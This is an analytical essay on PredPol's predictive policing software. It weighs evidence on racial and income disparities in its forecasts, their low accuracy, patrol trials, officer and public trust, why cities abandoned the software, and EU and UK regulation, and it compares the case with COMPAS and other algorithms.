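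In December 2021, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* presented a much larger body of evidence, drawn from PredPol forecasts that the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The two outlets limited their analysis to the 38 American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of forecasts, which totaled 5.9 million. In each jurisdiction, they ranked census block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents, by number of forecasts and compared the top and bottom 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole.

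| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

The most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions had an above-average share of households earning under $45,000 a year. In 10 jurisdictions, PredPol forecast crime at public housing nearly every day.

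The pattern is clearest for White residents, with forecasts generally less common where more of them lived. The figure for Latino residents, 21 of 38, is little more than half. Within jurisdictions, the correlations were fairly weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between a block group's forecasts and its population was 0.16 for Black residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for low-income households. Forecasts were therefore correlated with poverty at least as strongly as with race.

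Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes fell on shopping-center parking lots in affluent White areas, and the analysis counted them as affecting nearby residents. Because block groups were much larger than the boxes, the reporters also looked at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had barely changed since the 2010 census. In 36 of the 46 that were majority White, the forecasts most often landed on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents, so the block-group analysis may have understated the disparity.

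The leak also shows that PredPol made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. This weakens a defense raised in the Oakland dispute, that the software did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald said the company advised departments against forecasting such offences but left the decision to them.

### Bias or more crime?

MacDonald's main reply was that if some areas got more boxes, it was because residents there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". The journalist Jesse Singal made a similar argument at greater length in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022). He complained that the reporters had never checked whether the forecasts were accurate. He argued that an accurate forecast would pick out poorer and Blacker neighborhoods because people there are more often victims of crime.

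The Markup had pointed out that Black victims report violent crime more often than White victims do, which would inflate the forecasts for Black neighborhoods. Singal replied that this gap is small compared with the gap in victimization. In the federal survey figures he cites, 54% of Black victims of violent crime reported it, against 46% of White victims, while Black people were about 2.2 times as likely to be victims of a completed violent crime. At those rates, police would record about 2.6 times as much violent crime per Black person as per White person, compared with a true ratio of 2.2, so most of the disparity in the records would reflect a real difference in victimization.

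This is a strong objection to treating every disparity as an error. But the figures are national averages for violent crime, and PredPol ranked small places, often for property crime. Crime reporting rates can vary much more between places than between racial groups, as the Bogotá survey showed.

Singal is less fair about the missing accuracy check. The reporters explained in their published methodology why they couldn't do one, but he writes that they would surely have said so if something in the data had made it impossible. PredPol claimed that patrols deter crime, so a box without a crime could mean a bad forecast or a successful patrol, and telling these apart requires records of which boxes officers visited. After more than 100 requests for records, only two departments had supplied any. One department's records covered two days, and the other's were so sparse that the reporters doubted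 them.

Singal also objects to treating patrols as harmful in themselves. He cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. The poll is relevant to whether the extra patrols were a burden, but not to whether the forecasts put them in the right places.

Checking the forecasts' accuracy against police records would not have settled the dispute anyway, because the same gaps would affect both. A victim survey in some of the 38 jurisdictions, detailed enough to compare neighborhoods, would settle it. MacDonald and Singal would be right if the number of forecasts per surveyed crime were about the same everywhere. A higher number in Black and Latino neighborhoods would mean the forecasts were overstating crime there. Knowing whether an officer or a member of the public first reported each incident would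 also help, because it would separate skew caused by patrols from skew caused by reporting.

### The forecasts against recorded crime

The sparse records came from Plainfield, New Jersey, and were accurate. Police officials told the reporters that they had paid for the software but hardly ever used it, and that any visits to the boxes were coincidences. This made Plainfield a good place to test the accuracy of the software's predictions, because patrols could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes.

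The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,631 forecasts from 25 February to 18 December 2018, after excluding the 129 boxes that officers had visited. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. The match rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

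The hit rate means little without a baseline, because it mostly reflects how many small boxes the software drew. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, or about one a day, while PredPol issued about 80 forecasts a day. If each crime could match only one box, even perfect forecasts would have had a hit rate of 336/23,631, or 1.4%.

In the Los Angeles trial, on days when officers used the algorithm's maps, 81 crimes occurred in its roughly 8,700 boxes, or about 0.9 per 100 boxes. The rate for the trained analysts' boxes was about 0.5 per 100. By The Markup's measure, the algorithm failed more than 99% of the time, but it still did nearly twice as well as the analysts.

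A fairer measure is the share of crimes that fell inside a box, which in Plainfield was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup considers the forecasts only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it gives no score for randomly placed boxes, so it is hard to say how much better. The burglary forecasts look particularly poor, although the aftershock idea was supposed to suit burglary well. The software issued 10,141 burglary forecasts, which matched 8 of 116 burglaries.

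The low hit rate still matters to a police chief, because an officer who visited every box in Plainfield would almost never have gone to a place where the predicted crime then happened. The Markup reported that officers in Elgin, Illinois, had similar doubts, and that when their department raised them, the company answered that its forecasts might not work well where crime was rare.

### Trials of patrols in predicted areas

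Accurate forecasts are useful only if patrols then prevent crime. The best independent evidence comes from Philadelphia, where the police tested HunchLab, a rival program whose boxes were the same size as PredPol's. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions. In the first, commanders told officers about the boxes at roll call. In the second and third, a marked or an unmarked car also patrolled the boxes. Districts in the fourth carried on as usual. The trial targeted property crime in the summer of 2015 and violent crime the following winter. None of the researchers had a financial stake in the software.

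Marked cars were associated with 31% less property crime in and around the boxes, but this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 73% less crime to 78% more. The other two kinds of patrol made no clear difference to property crime, and none of the three produced a convincing reduction in violence. There was too little crime to measure the patrols' effects reliably. On about 40% of days, a typical comparison district had no property crime during the eight-hour shift, yet the software still had to choose three boxes there. In the comparison districts, the boxes and the squares around them covered about 7% of the land and contained about 14% of property crime.

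The experiment tested what officers should do once they have a forecast. It did not compare the software with an analyst. It also did not measure who was stopped or arrested, so it provides no evidence about bias.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied places in a large urban jurisdiction where the boxes moved for reasons unrelated to local crime. According to a newsletter's summary of an earlier draft, Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Policing* (2021), the software was PredPol, and the boxes moved because the system added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes it forecast. Jabri found that the police presence caused by the algorithm reduced serious property crime. This finding supports the company's claim about deterrence better than the Los Angeles estimate does, because the change in the boxes did not depend on how busy officers were. More recent work, such as the 2026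 Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, models where patrols would go but does not observe what officers do there.

### Did arrests "shoot up"?

Doctorow wrote about the leaked forecasts on Pluralistic the day The Markup published its analysis. He says that when PredPol sends police into a neighborhood, "arrests shoot up (you find crime where you look for it)", and that use of force rises too. He also says that police patrol White and affluent neighborhoods less when they rely on the software.

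The analysis does not support either statement. The Markup had millions of forecasts but almost no patrol records, so it could not show where officers went. For the departments that supplied arrest data, it found no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests, and arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day.

Doctorow may have been thinking of a different result. In all 11 departments with arrest data, the most-targeted neighborhoods had more arrests per person than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in three of five departments they had more use of force. But these differences between places would also appear if the software had merely picked neighborhoods where the police were already making arrests, which is how The Markup interprets them.

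The lack of correlation doesn't prove Doctorow wrong, because forecasts that officers ignore can't affect arrests. Plainfield hardly used its forecasts, and West Springfield, Massachusetts, never gave them to individual officers. The Los Angeles trial, where officers did use the maps, is better evidence for his argument, because officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. But arrests in the divisions as a whole did not rise, so the maps seem to have changed where officers made arrests but not how many they made.

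Doctorow's post also says that PredPol's founders concluded in 2018 that predictive policing reinforces and accelerates racial bias, and then did nothing about it. The paper he links to, the Indianapolis study, did find that patrols would fall more heavily on Black and Hispanic residents, and the company did not change its algorithm. But the study expressly left open whether the cause was biased policing or a higher rate of victimization.

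## Did cities and lawmakers accept the software as objective?

PredPol's sales pitch emphasized the data its program left out. On its blog, PredPol (2019) put "PredPol is Profiling" first in a list of five myths and replied that it collected only the type, place and time of each crime and a case number, all of which came from the victim. Promotional copy in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Why PredPol is not like Minority Report* said that the software therefore posed no "personal privacy or profiling concerns". The company later told reporters that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations, according to The Markup (2021). *PredPol is not a Black Box*, Brantingham's sales slides for New York's police, summed up the method as "event data + math".

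Leaving out race prevents a program from treating two otherwise identical places differently because of who lives there, but its forecasts can still send an officer to a Black neighborhood every shift. The data also didn't all come from victims, since the leaked forecasts included thousands for drug offences in Piscataway.

In the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), a joint statement issued 13 days after Doctorow's first post on the subject, civil rights groups warned that such tools could give the police an appearance of impartiality they had not earned. Whether the tools had this effect depends on the audience, because police managers, patrol officers and the public responded differently.

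### Managers and patrol officers

In a 2017 study of the Los Angeles police, the sociologist Sarah Brayne found that supervisors were more enthusiastic about the forecasts than patrol officers were. One supervisor said crime was now so low that people saw a cluster in three or four incidents and overreacted, because a human "cannot sort out what's noise". Most patrol officers told Brayne some version of "I already know where the crime's at." One captain usually responded by asking why, if they knew so much, there was still crime there.

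Brayne thinks officers resented software that devalued their experience and also saw it as a way for managers to watch them. The automatic locators in their cars stayed off because the union objected. The forecasts did have some influence. A sergeant once drove to a forecast box because its location seemed odd and he wanted to see what was going on there.

Brayne's best evidence for Doctorow's argument comes from a different Los Angeles program, Operation LASER, which scored people. Someone received five points each for gang affiliation, a violent criminal history, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one point, so a person's score rose when officers acted on it by stopping them. An officer explained the system by citing rules against targeting people by race, and said the department was "trying to cover and make sure everything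 is right on the front end". Others also said that legal compliance was part of the reason for the system. The points could protect the department legally even if no officer believed they were accurate.

The best record of what officers did with PredPol is the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, from March 2019. By then the department was using vehicle location data. In January 2019, police vehicles made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted less than 30 seconds. The visits totaled 1,293 hours, or about two hours a day in each of the city's 21 police areas. The inspector general thought that on most visits officers might have been driving through or past the box, and could not tell whether the forecast was the reason. One box, with 458 visits, contained a police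 facility.

An officer who made only a short visit may still have trusted the forecast, because the program asked officers to be visible in the boxes between calls, and driving through provides some visibility. The records were also unreliable. For the Devonshire area, one tracking system showed 3,877 hours in the boxes over a year and another showed 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. The inspector general therefore reached no conclusion about whether PredPol reduced crime. Still, these figures give little sign that the forecasts had great authority over patrol officers.

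Officers in Plainfield hardly used the software, but the company's website quoted a sergeant there who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. "I love our successes," he said. He cited a robbery as an example, but a captain told The Markup that he knew nothing about it. The department had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year.

Brayne and Christin found similar resistance to predictive algorithms when they compared police with legal professionals. Both groups dragged their feet and obscured data. They argue that the technology moves discretion to less visible parts of an organization instead of removing it. According to *The uberization of policing*, many officers understood that errors and biases in the data limited the predictions, and some were reluctant to use them.

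*Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* offers evidence on the other side. It describes a police agent who took a boy for a pickpocket because of what a screen displayed, and argues that technology can "solidify" suspicion even though many officers know that police databases contain errors. This may be more of a danger with person-based systems, which direct suspicion at particular people, than with PredPol, whose boxes only mark locations.

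*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers that helps reconcile these findings. The officers used a mock AI system that predicted how offenders would flee after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to choose where to go to help close off the area. They trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

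This finding counts against the idea that officers simply obey a computer, but it fits well with Doctorow's description of PredPol as "confirmation bias as a service." An officer who expects crime in a poor neighborhood will accept a forecast that points there and doubt one that points elsewhere. A biased forecast could then reinforce officers' habits, and a fair one would do little to correct them. However, Selten and colleagues studied pursuits, and officers may have weaker opinions about where to patrol during a quiet hour.

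### Does the public find an algorithm fairer?

Doctorow's syllogism, that math can't be racist, implies that people would find a patrol decision fairer if an algorithm made it. In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues tested a similar prediction with 642 UK residents. Some participants read about an inspector deciding whether to send extra officers to a crime hot spot, and others about a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search someone. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm, and the decision either succeeded or failed.

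In the hot-spot story, participants trusted the decision much less when it came from the algorithm, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and thought it was less fair. In the stop-and-search story, the source of the decision made no difference to trust, and participants rated the algorithm as slightly fairer. Across both stories there was no significant difference in fairness, although according to the paper's abstract, people see algorithmic decisions as less fair.

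Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public already knows about bias in stop and search, and so may be more open to letting a machine make that decision. If so, an algorithm would look better than an officer only where people distrust the officer. That would be a problem for PredPol's critics, because departments with bad reputations would have the most to gain from buying software. But the sample was young and mostly female, and participants read a short description of an unnamed technology, with none of PredPol's sales claims.

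Opinions also depend on what the algorithm is used for. Johnson and Zhang (2025) found that American parents considered algorithms fairer than lotteries and other traditional ways of allocating scarce school tutoring. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 American adults for *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* and found some evidence that Black respondents supported predictive policing less. An appearance of objectivity may therefore be least persuasive to the people a biased forecast would harm.

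### Why departments gave it up

Los Angeles officially cited money as its reason for dropping PredPol. After the inspector general's review, Courthouse News reported that the department had called its data-driven methods objective and critical to public safety. Chief Michel Moore argued that giving up PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. The department ended its LASER zones in April 2019 but kept PredPol. That October, the police commission's president asked the inspector general to keep checking that the program did not disproportionately affect some communities, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

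In a memo of 15 April 2020, the department ended its use of PredPol immediately, citing the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported that Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was community organizing. The previous October, the coalition had collected signatures from 450 academics who opposed the thinking behind the algorithm.

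The budget explanation is plausible. The inspector general had noted in 2019 that the department was getting PredPol for free, so a new bill would have been a good reason to reconsider. But a program is easier to cut after an official review has failed to find evidence that it works, and the campaign had helped make PredPol's effectiveness an issue. The department did not say that the forecasts were biased.

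Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, gave bias as a reason for banning predictive policing. Its police chief, Andy Mills, had stopped using the software in 2017, and the city council voted unanimously for the ban in June 2020, the first in an American city. Mills said that the method had put officers in conflict with communities. The ordinance lets the council approve a system if it finds that the technology is based on peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021.

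Other departments stopped using the software with less publicity. Plainfield dropped it, and a captain there said the money would have been better spent on a summer mentoring program. Elgin, Illinois, also stopped, and its deputy chief called PredPol "bias-by-proxy", according to Criminal Legal News.

Some mathematicians feared that their expertise would make police practices look scientific. In a June 2020 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, a group of them urged colleagues to stop working with police departments and named PredPol as an example. They argued that it was too easy to create a "scientific" veneer for racism, and called for public audits of algorithms with a potentially large impact. More than 1,500 mathematicians signed the letter, according to Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*.

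After PredPol became Geolitica, it moved away from forecasting as its main product. In a pitch to the police in San Ramon, California, the company offered three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest. When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking was hiring its engineers and acquiring some of its intellectual property, but not the forecasting code.

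SoundThinking needed that code less than most buyers would, because it had owned HunchLab, the forecasting program tested in Philadelphia, since 2018. Geolitica's customers moved to SoundThinking's patrol product, ResourceRouter, which grew out of HunchLab. SoundThinking has gone on selling ResourceRouter, so patrol forecasting has continued after the end of PredPol.

### Rules that leave PredPol out

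The EU's ban on some predictive policing would not have covered PredPol, because it applies only to predictions about people. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

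PredPol makes predictions about places, so it does not meet the first condition. The European Commission confirmed this in its February 2025 guidelines, which put place-based prediction outside the ban in principle. The answer changes if police use the information about places to profile particular people. For example, a program that raises someone's risk score because of their address could fall under the ban, but only if it relied solely on profiling and personal characteristics.

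The Act also sets testing and data quality requirements for a list of high-risk police systems, but the list doesn't clearly cover PredPol either, because its entries on forecasting concern the risk that a person will offend or become a victim. In 2023 the European Parliament supported a broader ban than the one in the Act, which referred to location and past criminal behavior as well as profiling.

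The law therefore treats predictions about places as less dangerous than risk scores for individuals. One argument for this is that a score can follow a person for years, and an officer can use it to justify a stop. But the disparity in PredPol's forecasts came from predictions about places, and residents of a heavily patrolled block have no individual decision to challenge.

Place-based forecasting is also the more common kind in Britain. Amnesty International UK's report *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, found that 32 police forces had used geographic systems and 11 had used systems that assessed individuals. Amnesty called for a ban on both. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for work on a live crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030. It plans to combine records from police, councils and social services, including the behavior of known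 offenders. Such a map could blur the distinction between forecasting places and assessing individuals. The EU's ban depends on that distinction, though it does not apply to British police.

In the United States, most rules specific to predictive policing are local, so a city council can ban the software, as Santa Cruz did, while a neighboring town buys it. White House rules on AI risk apply to federal agencies, not to the city and county departments that bought PredPol. In January 2024, several members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that grants did not support discrimination.

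### The case as a precedent

Critics of AI often cite PredPol alongside systems unrelated to police patrols. Chiodo's text, published in October 2026, contains the notes for an ethics course for mathematicians at Cambridge. In it, Chiodo discusses PredPol along with COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and algorithms that recommend videos or score borrowers. Chiodo concludes that putting a decision into an algorithm "calcifies" bias rather than washing it away.

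Chiodo's notes begin with the cautious claim that such a system "can" introduce feedback loops. But Chiodo then writes that Ensign and colleagues showed that using PredPol makes hot spots hotter and cold spots colder whenever crime is uneven. Their evidence came from an urn model and simulations, not from a working police department, so Chiodo presents a simulation result as a fact about deployment.

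Some of the technical description is doubtful too. Chiodo says the program set its parameters from the previous 180 days of records, while the inspector general described 10 years of data in Los Angeles. Chiodo also says the algorithm has a second component, a set of equations in which visible crime attracts more criminals, but the formula PredPol's founders tested in Los Angeles has no such term.

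The notes also call the perceived authority of predictive algorithms "almost unquestionable" and say a judge is highly unlikely to question a computer. But the patrol officers Brayne met questioned their algorithms all the time, and Brayne and Christin also found resistance among legal professionals. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Gizmodo that its members do not learn when crime prediction software has led to charges. They can't challenge a forecast they don't know about, even before a skeptical judge.

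How well the comparison with other systems holds depends partly on whether a system's decisions shape its future data and whether anyone has an independent measure of the truth. For drug offences, PredPol's predictions do shape its future data, and there is an independent measure only where a health survey is available.

Bail and sentencing tools come closest. When a court detains a defendant, the data can't show whether that person would have offended if released. For released defendants, the usual measure of reoffending is another arrest, which depends partly on where police patrol. Chiodo cites an analysis by the news organization ProPublica in which COMPAS wrongly labeled 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders, however, the arrest records will misstate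 the size of that gap.

Credit scoring has a similar gap in its data but a more reliable measure of what it predicts. A lender doesn't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so an unfair rejection rule can last for years. But a rejection doesn't add a default to the data the way a patrol can add a recorded crime, so the error doesn't reinforce itself in the same way. A lender can also check the rule by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays.

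An employer could try something similar with job applicants, at a higher cost, but would usually have to judge the results by managers' ratings. If the managers are prejudiced, their ratings will be too, which is the same problem PredPol has with police records.

Video recommendations shape their own data even more directly, since people can mostly watch only what they find. But the platform measures viewing time accurately. If the system recommends distressing videos because people keep watching them, the problem may be its goal rather than its data, in which case better records would not help.

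These differences affect which remedy makes sense. PredPol's history supports testing software before buying it. *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) reports that none of more than 50 agencies surveyed said they had examined whether their data-driven approach worked. This doesn't show that they all thought the software was objective, because some may have found it cheap or used it too little to care. The inspector general recommended independent evaluations, regular public reports on use and results, and consultation before Los Angeles adopted anything similar. Access to data also matters, because even reporters with millions of leaked forecasts could not tell where officers had gone.

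A test before purchase is only as reliable as the records it uses, and PredPol beat the Los Angeles analysts at predicting recorded crime. The Santa Cruz ordinance requires more than accuracy, because the council must find that a system will not perpetuate bias. A vendor would probably struggle to show that without a detailed survey of victims, so the ordinance may work as an outright ban even though it allows exceptions.
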